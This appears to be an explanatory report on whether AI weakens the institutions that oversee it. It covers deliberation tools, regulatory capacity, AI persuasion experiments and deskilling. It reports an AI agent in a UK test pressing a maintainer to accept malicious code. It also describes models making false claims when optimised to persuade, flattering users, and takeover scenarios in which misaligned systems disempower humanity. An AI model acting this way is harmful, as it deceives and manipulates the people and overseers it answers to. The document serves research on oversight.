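AI might also let far more people take part in oversight. A citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people study a policy and make recommendations, typically has between 50 and 200 members. Larger discussions are expensive because they need venues and trained facilitators. In *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that language models could do much of the facilitators' work for tens of thousands of people at once. A model could ask each person a question or two to make them think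 before posting, group and summarise thousands of contributions, and discourage abuse. Each extra participant would require only some extra computation, and the price of computation for work of the same quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year.

The same methods could help the agency with 40,000 letters. The British government already has a tool, Consult, that sorts responses to public consultations. Enríquez and colleagues say agencies already struggled to learn anything from mass comment periods before language models existed, because many comments repeated one another and few people engaged with others' arguments.

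The studies that Enríquez and colleagues cite find that people who deliberate learn more facts, take more moderate positions and feel less hostile to their opponents. Much of this evidence comes from small forums with human facilitators, so it doesn't show that a model would do as well. Enríquez and colleagues concede that models often leave minority views out of summaries and tell users what they want to hear, and that they may encourage people to rely on them too much. They would keep language models away from formal decisions, which limits how useful their proposal is to an inspector or a safety team.

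Their account of social media is also a warning about their own proposal. People expected social media to give everyone a voice, but companies earned more from advertising when posts provoked outrage, and public discussion got worse. Users of deliberation software may prefer agreement to a good argument, and the company that sells it might then earn more by giving them agreement.

### Failures that came before capable AI

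Governments ignored warnings long before capable AI existed. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, says he thinks they would ignore warnings about AI too. He calls the pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning about biological risks and predicts that society will waste it. He doubts that governments will even stop gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, although he thinks its benefits are dubious and only a handful of academics defend it. He expects governments to restrain AI even less because it has enormous business interests behind it.

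He thinks the final period before a catastrophe will look more like *Catch-22* than *Saving Private Ryan*. Developers might find that a system is drawing up plans to kill everyone, and retrain it until the plans no longer appear. People who object might have too little influence to stop the project. Or a state might already be using a copy of the code dangerously, leading the developer to decide that releasing its own version is the lesser risk. In each case, someone correctly recognizes the danger, but pressure and poor incentives cause a failure that more expertise would do little to prevent.

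Carlsmith found the example of gain-of-function research fairly compelling, but he replied to Soares that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had provoked strong reactions even though they were much smaller disasters than the pandemic. If an AI system crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, he could easily picture research bans and even countries threatening to bomb one another's computing clusters. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but he thinks it unlikely that a system would be capable of that much damage but no more. Carlsmith also pointed out that some kinds of incompetence are useful, since people who overreact to small accidents or distrust anything new will slow AI down.

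Soares puts the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 77%, and Carlsmith puts it at about 5%. Soares gives 85% to people being able to build capable AI that plans and understands its situation by then, 95% to alignment being hard enough that developers are tempted to release misaligned systems, and 95% to those systems disempowering humanity. He suspects that Carlsmith's lower number comes partly from Carlsmith's method, because anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about three steps will give each about 50% and end up near 12.5%. If the steps share an underlying cause, the later probabilities should be much higher once the earlier steps have happened.

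Carlsmith accepted that a common cause, such as a sudden jump in AI capability or general incompetence, might make alignment harder and society's response worse. But he called the difficulty of alignment and the quality of the response "pretty uncorrelated, in a metaphysical sense". He thought the best candidates for a connection were ways that learning about one could change our expectations of the other. For instance, if the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turns out to be right about alignment, he is more likely to be right about everything else.

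Carlsmith is probably right that the difficulty of alignment doesn't by itself make a legislature slower. But AI's capability could affect both how hard alignment is and how well a legislature keeps up. A sudden jump in capability, which is his own example, would leave researchers less time to solve alignment and governments less time to respond.

Soares's pessimism also limits how much AI could raise the chance that institutions fail. If that chance were already 95%, capable AI could add at most five percentage points, so someone this pessimistic has little reason to worry that AI will make overseers worse.

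### Races, slow regulators and staff cuts

Narayanan and Kapoor are much less gloomy than Soares, but they also attribute weak oversight mainly to old causes. American steamboat companies, meatpackers, mines and clothing factories once neglected safety because other people bore much of the harm and could not easily judge the danger. Regulation stopped these races to the bottom by making companies pay for the harm. Self-driving cars are a recent case. Cruise, which was more aggressive than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

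Regulators have done worse with social media. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is because it is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm harmed someone than that a car did, and because society has had over a century to develop standards for transport. The second reason would apply to any new technology, but the first helps their case less, because recommendation algorithms are a kind of AI. If regulators fail because they can't trace what an AI system did, then AI has caused a relative decline.

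In 2025 the two also wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, and that the rate of adoption was worth watching. An official inventory updated in April 2026, which Caputo cites, counted 3,611 uses of AI in US federal agencies, 445 of them "high-impact". The total doesn't show how much officials depend on these systems, but it makes the 2025 observation less reassuring.

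In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, against restricting which models companies may release. They prefer *resilience*, spreading defences across society so that safety doesn't depend on any single barrier. They attribute governments' reluctance to fund it to "sclerosis" in the US federal government and to the fact that rules for AI companies are easier to justify than rules for society at large. They warn that policymakers who neglect this work may later have to impose harsher and less effective rules. In his slides for a World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan is more optimistic about the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track." This optimism is hard to reconcile with the sclerosis he and Kapoor describe, unless that problem is easy to fix.

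The US government has also deliberately reduced the capacity of its agencies, and Caputo describes the main steps. In February 2025 President Trump ordered agency heads to prepare large-scale staff cuts, and in March he ordered seven government bodies to shrink to the minimum the law requires. A rule issued in February 2026 lets the government dismiss some career officials at will, without the usual procedures and appeals, and an order in June put it into effect. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the leaders of expert agencies from removal by the president.

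An official who can lose her job over an unwelcome finding has a reason to keep it to herself, however good her software is. These measures could therefore weaken every part of institutional competence. AI systems did not order them, and they could have happened without capable AI. Caputo explains the court rulings as an attempt to make government simple enough for outsiders to understand, which judges might have wanted anyway.

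The government was also telling the same agencies to adopt AI faster. If officials dismiss inspectors because they think software can do the work, AI is a cause of the cuts even if the software turns out to be useless. The dates don't show whether this happened. The order to prepare staff cuts came about seven weeks before the April 2025 memorandum on speeding up AI adoption, but politicians were already excited about AI when the order was issued.

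Competition can also weaken safety commitments inside a company. In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This change fits the idea of a common cause well. Anthropic's safety staff may be as skilled as before, but they have lost a rule they could have used to stop a dangerous project.

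Anthropic's explanation deserves some suspicion, because a company that wants to escape an expensive promise has a motive to blame its rivals. Competition also doesn't prevent every pause, since OpenAI stopped some of its training later in 2026 after security incidents. And the race is intense partly because capable models earn so much money. The direct link excludes this by definition, but an estimate of the *total* effect of capability on oversight would have to include it.

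These cases show that institutions can fail without AI, but AI could still directly make failure more common, just as smoking causes lung cancer although people who never smoked also get it. To rule that out, those who blame older causes would need to compare institutions that have similar budgets and competition but use different amounts of AI.

### Shah and Dai on AI persuasion

Rohin Shah and Wei Dai, who both write about AI safety, put numbers on part of this disagreement in a 2021 online discussion. Dai asked Shah to imagine that someone receives a new moral argument from a friend, and the recipient's AI assistant can't tell whether the friend is sincere or influenced by a hostile AI system. Shah thought the assistant should explain its worry and let the recipient decide. Dai replied that careless people would read such messages and fall for them, while careful people would stop discussing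 philosophy with anyone.

Shah hoped that an AI assistant could recognise an argument designed to persuade, or at least point out that there were equally persuasive arguments on the other side. Dai wasn't reassured, because people can fall for bad counterarguments too.

Shah then offered what he called some very fake numbers, guessing that a failure of intent alignment was 100 times as likely as AI persuasion to be an existential problem. Dai put the ratio between 1 and 5. If the risk from misalignment is 10%, the risk from persuasion is 0.1% by Shah's ratio, which he confirmed was about right, and between 2% and 10% by Dai's. Shah had said beforehand that if the numbers had favoured persuasion, he would probably have distrusted them instead of changing his mind, so his figures mostly reflect what he already believed.

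Shah used "the risk from persuasion" to mean the chance of a catastrophe that would not have happened if someone had solved AI persuasion and changed nothing else. He gave three reasons for thinking this risk is small.

1. Several things have to go wrong. People must choose to use AI for persuasion, the defences must fail or go unused, and the damage must be bad enough to cause an existential catastrophe.
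2. He thought he could find between 10 and 300 other risks that would sound about as plausible after a similar amount of discussion. On his definition only one risk can be responsible for any catastrophe, so the probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. If the risks are equally likely, each can be at most 1 in 10, or at most 1 in 300 if there are 300 of them.
3. Catastrophe may be *overdetermined*, meaning that it would have happened anyway. If AI persuasion became a serious problem, society was probably terrible at coordinating, and some other problem would have destroyed it even if someone had solved persuasion.

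The overdetermination argument works if bad coordination has nothing to do with persuasion. Suppose a badly coordinated society faces twenty other problems, each with an independent 10% chance of destroying it. It survives all twenty only about 12% of the time, so solving persuasion would usually not save it.

But Kokotajlo worried that persuasion would make society worse at solving problems in general, so it could be one cause of bad coordination. Suppose that in a well-coordinated society each of the twenty problems has a 0.5% chance of causing disaster. The total risk is then about 10%, compared with 88% in the badly coordinated society. If AI persuasion makes bad coordination one percentage point more likely, the total risk rises by nearly 0.8 percentage points, almost eight times Shah's figure. This estimate ignores any catastrophe that persuasion causes directly.

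These numbers are also invented, but they show where the argument fails. As a badly coordinated society faces more dangers, it gains less from removing any one of them and more from coordinating better. Shah's definition makes this easy to miss, because if leaving the world "otherwise exactly the same" means leaving coordination as bad as before, his figure excludes the main way persuasion could weaken oversight.

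Shah also thought overdetermination applied much less to alignment, because he saw it as a more direct technical challenge. A society might coordinate well and still fail to solve a very hard problem. But a misaligned system usually does damage only after someone has built it, released it or failed to contain it, and nobody has stopped them. Worlds where that happens are also likely to coordinate badly, so part of Shah's hundredfold gap comes from applying the argument unevenly.

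Dai's best evidence of bad coordination was the pandemic. He argued that governments could have stockpiled good respirators, mailed one to everyone and required people to wear them, at a tiny fraction of what the pandemic cost. Their failure to do so supports his view that society can't be relied on to solve such problems through laws and norms. It also supports Soares, because AI didn't cause the failure, and if governments are always that bad, persuasion can't make them much worse. The direct link would matter most if institutions can now prevent some catastrophes but would lose that ability under moderate pressure.

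### Questions that could settle the dispute

The three positions give different answers to several factual questions.

| Question | AI weakens overseers | AI strengthens them | Older causes dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do officials judge cases better after a year of using AI? | No, and they do worse without it | Yes | A little, but their decisions hardly change |
| If both sides have AI, who gains more? | The company | The overseer | Whoever already had more money and legal power |
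| Does AI spread false beliefs among decision-makers faster than it corrects them? | Yes | No | It matters little, because they follow their interests |
| If competition eased but AI stayed as capable, would oversight recover? | Only partly | It would be improving anyway | Yes, mostly |

Researchers could test the first two by giving some inspectors an AI system and others none, planting faults in the files, and counting how many each group finds. Testing the inspectors again without the system would show whether they had lost any skill. The US staff cuts also allow a useful comparison, because agencies with similar losses may adopt AI at different speeds. If the faster adopters catch more violations, that would support the optimists, but if all the agencies decline at the same rate, the cuts are probably to blame.

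Nobody can stop the competition between AI developers to test its effects. The nearest substitute may be to study public bodies that use a lot of AI but have no competitors, such as tax authorities. If their staff also stopped noticing errors after these bodies adopted AI, competition would be a poor explanation for that failure.

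## Whether AI can change overseers' minds

A company that wants to release a risky model could use AI to persuade the people who might stop it. Kokotajlo feared that this kind of persuasion would damage a whole society's reasoning. It could weaken oversight as AI advances only if AI can change people's minds, gets better at this as it becomes more capable, and can persuade officials and safety staff, who have expertise, advisers and time to think. Experiments leave little doubt that AI can persuade ordinary people. The evidence that more capable AI is more persuasive is weaker, and almost nobody has tested AI persuasion on overseers.

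Persuasion makes an institution less competent only if it leads overseers to worse decisions, so it matters whether the persuasive arguments are accurate. An official who changes her mind may have been wrong before, like the people whom GPT-4 Turbo talked out of conspiracy theories.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade for a living or for sport. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026, with 6,923 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

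In three of the experiments, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted about it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers counted only the shift beyond the control group's.

The human persuaders were experienced and had reason to try hard. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the positions they expected to argue best, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

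| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI shifted opinion by about 13 points on average. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

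The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what that AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards the debaters used more facts, but their results improved by only one point, which could be due to chance. AI still led by 4.1 points.

Slowing the AI down had a much larger effect. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

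The difference in persuasiveness is probably due to the amount of information. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and restricted AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted statistically for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. But this is a correlation between 13 averages, and the restriction also changed the speed and length of the messages, so the number of claims may not be the whole explanation. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did. Participants were also hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false.

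The regulator reading a fluent safety report also receives more claims than she can check, but she can read at her own pace, ask for the raw data and delay her decision until it arrives.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, which the canvassers' firm had raised money for for seven years. Canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. So AI can affect what people do as well as what they say they think, at least when little is at stake.

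AI's effect on people's opinions may be a poor guide to its effect on their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on 14,779 people in which AI raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. The experiments showed no sign that AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. Approving the release of an AI system is an action, so a survey of an official's opinions might not reveal what AI would lead her to do.

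The effects also faded. In September 2026, participants in the debating experiments gave their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. The shift from AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift from human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Unlike a legislature that debates a bill for two years, a safety team that must decide on Friday whether to release a model on Monday doesn't have time to recover from one persuasive conversation.

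### Larger models and better training

In an earlier project, much of the same team studied what makes AI persuasive (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models of very different sizes. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model made it about 1.6 points more persuasive.

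*Post-training*, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, could matter more than scale. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were probably the same size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. The researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in computation would add 3.2 points.

The researchers also trained a model to predict which replies would change someone's mind, and had it choose the best of at least 12 drafts at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A lobbyist therefore might not need the most advanced AI or its developer's permission.

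Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. This counts against the idea that AI will weaken institutions by fitting its arguments to each official, and suggests that companies would gain more from using it to produce plausible text in volume. Still, the models had only a participant's opinion, the reasons for it and a few personal details such as age and party, whereas a lobbyist could give a model ten years of an official's speeches and decisions.

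The models usually made more errors when they were more persuasive. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a system with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be false.

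The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Among models with identical post-training, larger ones were more accurate. So a more capable model could in principle persuade people with true claims, but a developer who rewards only persuasion has no reason to expect that. This fits Christiano's worry about goals that are easy to measure.

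Results over time also suggest, though less clearly, that AI is becoming more persuasive. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, from the Stanford Department of Sociology, describes research in which messages from earlier models moved opinion by 2 to 4 points, about as much as messages by ordinary people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports no evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet persuaded Americans better than a 30-to-60-second campaign video. A year later, newer models were beating champion debaters. But the models were compared with written messages, a video and live debaters, so these results don't track a single measure over time.

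Researchers also disagree about whether conversation helps. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which conversations did no better than a single basic argument. This matters for oversight because officials get most of a company's arguments in documents. If conversation is essential, AI will mostly influence them through chatbots they choose to use.

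General capability therefore seems to make AI more persuasive, but forecasters can't predict how persuasive AI will be from its capability alone. They also need to know whether developers are training models to persuade, and whom those developers want to convince.

### When the target is an official

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether AI's arguments change the minds of sitting legislators, regulators or safety staff at AI developers. Existing studies of officials cover other questions.

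In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, wrote the rest after training on the students' letters. They report in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that the response rates differed by only 2% overall and were almost identical on gun control and health. At least one legislator became suspicious of a letter whose writer was described as a single father but named Rebecca. The experiment shows that legislators' offices often took machine-written letters for real ones, but not that any letter changed a vote. Assistants, rather than the legislators themselves, may have written some of the replies.

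Later work also doesn't show whether AI can change overseers' minds. In *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025), civil servants found citizens' messages clearer and easier to answer after AI had edited them, but no more urgent. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) offers a way to identify AI-written passages. This can show that legislators use AI to write, but not that it has changed what they believe. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, the documents governments release give only a limited picture of such influence.

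The closest comparison between officials and the public comes from a study of US Army cadets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile under time pressure. The cadets usually then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers. They did so a little over half as often as 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer if they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, but this made almost no difference to the public.

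Kahn and her co-authors think that military education may have helped, though they don't claim to have proved it. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that people who can already do a task have less reason to take advice about it. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. The advice in the test was a bare recommendation about a picture, which is very different from a long argument about whether a model is safe.

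Knowledge also gave a little protection in the debating experiments. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The more knowledgeable group were members of the public with above-average knowledge of British policy, and a specialist might resist better. But an AI regulator may be a specialist in law or statistics and a beginner on the question she has to decide, such as whether a new kind of test can detect a new kind of fault.

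Officials also have procedures that make them slow to change their positions. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites an analysis of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which roughly two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency can answer an argument without accepting it, which participants in a survey experiment have no reason to do. But if much of the remaining third reflects real influence, comments still change many rules.

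Colleagues can protect against one official's mistakes, but they help less if AI can persuade them too. Suppose, using invented error rates, that three officials vote on each release and that each one, judging independently, is wrong 30% of the time. The majority is then wrong only about 22% of the time. If persuasive AI raises each official's error rate to 40% and their errors remain independent, the majority is wrong about 35% of the time, a larger increase than any one member's. The majority is wrong even more often if all three hear the same argument and make the same mistake.

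In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent in one of its tests had pressed the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. The human reviewer refused to approve it, according to Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026). An outsider who had raised the alarm began to doubt his conclusion, but he checked again and stood by it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). One case can't show how often people resist, but the outsider could test the claim for himself, which participants in the persuasion experiments mostly couldn't do.

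### Attention, opponents and distrust

The participants in these experiments were paid to have a conversation at a computer. Few people would otherwise spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that this may limit AI's influence outside a survey. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will swing elections, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could influence overseers, because reading long arguments is part of their job. US agencies, for example, have to consider the public comments they receive on a proposed rule, however many there are.

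In the debating experiments, nobody answered the AI's arguments, whereas most overseers also hear from the other side. Experiments during real elections are a little closer to officials' working conditions, because voters have already heard from rival campaigns. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris, and her supporters a little over two points towards him. The shift was between 10 and 14 points on the legalisation of psychedelics, which most people have heard much less about. But chatbots also moved voters' ratings by about ten points in Canada and Poland, which also had rival campaigns, so competing messages can't fully explain why the shifts between Trump and Harris were smaller.

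In debates over AI oversight, a company can support its case with hundreds of unpublished test results, which a campaign group that has never seen them can't easily dispute. Giving both sides the same AI would not remove the group's disadvantage, but a law requiring the company to share its results might.

People may learn to distrust arguments from AI, but so far, telling them that a message came from AI seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment that, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*, had 1,500 US participants and used topics that were neither widely discussed nor highly polarising, such as geoengineering and drug imports. The label was flattering, however, because it attributed the message to an "expert AI model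 trained in U.S. policy". A regulator would know that the message came from a company with a lot of money at stake, and her distrust of the company might protect her even if she didn't particularly distrust AI.

Overseers can also use AI to defend themselves, which is easier when the attempt to influence them depends on volume. Caputo proposes that agencies use AI to group comments by the issue they raise. Form letters would count as a sign of public concern but not as independent technical evidence, and software would flag near-duplicates generated by one organisation. An official facing 40,000 letters might then have thirty arguments to consider. Software can also check facts. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of claims, and its ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' (a correlation of 0.84). Such a tool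 would help with the false claims that participants failed to notice. It would be much less useful for claims about a company's own unpublished tests, because there would be nothing on the web to check them against.

The defending model may itself be open to persuasion. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines how far the order, number and style of arguments can sway models that decide hard legal questions after reading both sides. A company that knew which model an agency used could try thousands of versions of a document on its own copy of the model and submit the one that worked best, which it can't do with a human official. An agency would be safer if it used AI to find claims that need checking and left the judgement to people.

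### An experiment on overseers

To settle the matter, researchers would have to give overseers decisions with known right answers. They could give regulators, legislative staff, developers' safety staff and, for comparison, ordinary people files on AI models that a company wants to release. Half the files would contain a serious fault that the researchers had planted. Each participant would then receive an argument for releasing the model from a human lobbyist, an older AI model or a current one, chosen at random. The two AI models would need the same instructions and persuasion training, so that any difference in how much they persuaded people came from general capability.

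The researchers would count how often participants approved a faulty model or refused a sound one, because a change of opinion alone can't show whether judgement has improved. Some participants would decide alone within an hour. Others would have a week, colleagues to consult, an opponent arguing against release, and software for checking claims.

If experts with all this help still approved more faulty models after hearing from the newer AI than from the older one, that would be strong evidence that more capable AI weakens oversight through persuasion. If only ordinary people did worse with the newer AI, the experiments on the public would be weak evidence about institutions. If experts made fewer mistakes with the newer AI, its arguments would be making them more competent.

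The main obstacle is finding enough experts. The researchers would need about 350 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 30% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. There may not be enough AI regulators in the world for that, so each would have to judge several files, and the researchers would probably have to add people with similar jobs, such as reviewers of new medicines. Developers would also have to let their safety staff take part.

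## Whether reliance on AI erodes expertise and shared facts

Using AI could make overseers less competent even if nobody tried to persuade them of anything. Staff who hand a task to AI practise it less. In time they can no longer tell good work from bad, and eventually nobody at the institution can check what the AI produces. This would be an absolute decline in competence and a form of *epistemic erosion*, the loss of the expertise, independent judgement and shared facts on which good decisions depend.

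There is good evidence that people delegate to AI and then practise less, but the evidence that their skills suffer is mixed. The people studied were doctors, programmers, students and paid volunteers, and no published study appears to have followed an oversight institution long enough to see whether it runs out of people who can check the work.

Two studies measured how tempting it is to delegate work to AI, one of them unintentionally. In a pilot study described in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the programmers asked to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), participants could use GPT-5 however they liked on a set of fraction problems, and 61% said they had mainly used it to get the answers.

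### Losing a skill and never learning it

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI software draws a box on the doctor's screen around anything that looks like a growth. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall of six percentage points, but its true size could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study was not randomised, so a change in the season or in the kind of patient could account for some of the fall.

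*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline. The study followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
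|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

When the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the removal than at the start.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they did the unassisted procedures, but the Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all. So the Polish study may have measured a temporary effect, such as doctors looking less carefully because they were used to the software's help. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may hardly have relied on it, which would make them unlikely to lose skill by using it. The Norwegian study also doesn't rule out a moderate loss of skill. Its results for the experienced doctors are compatible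 with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise.

An agency that adopts AI will rarely give it up, so its staff would be like the Polish doctors, using AI in most cases and working without it in a few. If their work without AI suffers only because they pay less attention, that is much easier to fix than lost expertise.

Failing to learn skills because of AI may be a bigger problem than losing them. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, and hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives a slightly larger gap in its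 summary of the experiment, with averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask why a piece of code fails. Debugging is the skill people most need when they check a machine's work. Lack of practice probably explains the gap, because the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. The four people who had the assistant write everything finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, about the same as the group without AI.

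These subgroups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones may have asked better questions. The quiz also came right after about half an hour's work with a library that nobody needed for their job, so it can't show how much a new employee would know after a year.

Liu and colleagues ran larger experiments, with 1,222 participants in all, and the effect shrank when they improved the design. In the first experiment, people worked on 12 practice problems about fractions with or without GPT-5, then on three more without it. The AI group solved 57% of the final three and the control group 73%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but kept those who had got their answers from AI. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a short test at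 the start, and the gap fell to six points, 71% against 77%.

Six points is still a noticeable drop after about ten minutes of help. As with the programmers, the effect depended on how people used the AI. Those who mainly took answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%, although the two groups had done about equally well at the start. Liu and colleagues think that using AI also makes people less willing to persist with a hard problem. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems and the control group skipped 11%, but in the second the difference could have been due to chance. Participants were paid the same whether they tried or not, while an inspector has stronger reasons to keep going.

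Judging whether news is real is closer to an overseer's work than solving fractions is. Mansoor's *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds* describes a four-week MIT study in which 67 people judged pairs of headlines and images. Talking to a chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points, MIT Media Lab reports. Without it, they ended up 15% worse than when they started, though about a quarter of them felt they had improved. The study is small, but the mistaken confidence is worrying because people who think they are getting better won't ask for training.

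All these periods are short compared with the life of an institution. Suppose an agency has 20 inspectors and replaces two of them each year. Even if AI never harmed the skills of inspectors who were already trained, after ten years the agency could have no one who had learned to inspect without it. An hour-long experiment can show that recruits learn less, but not whether the agency would notice and train them differently.

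### Accepting wrong answers

People who still have a skill don't always use it. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make a skilled inspector as ineffective as an unskilled one.

Nicolas Spatola thinks that the way an AI system helps people affects how well they check it later. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises his experiments, in which people who received direct answers came to rely on the system more over time than people whose system helped them think the problem through. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. In other work, he found that advice from human experts still influenced people more than advice from algorithms, but that outside expertise of either kind changed how people judged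 their own decisions.

If this holds for officials, an agency could look more efficient for months while its staff became less watchful. Spatola argues that deadlines and productivity targets would worsen the problem, since an official who questions the system loses time and may get no credit. But his article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, and he has no data from a working agency.

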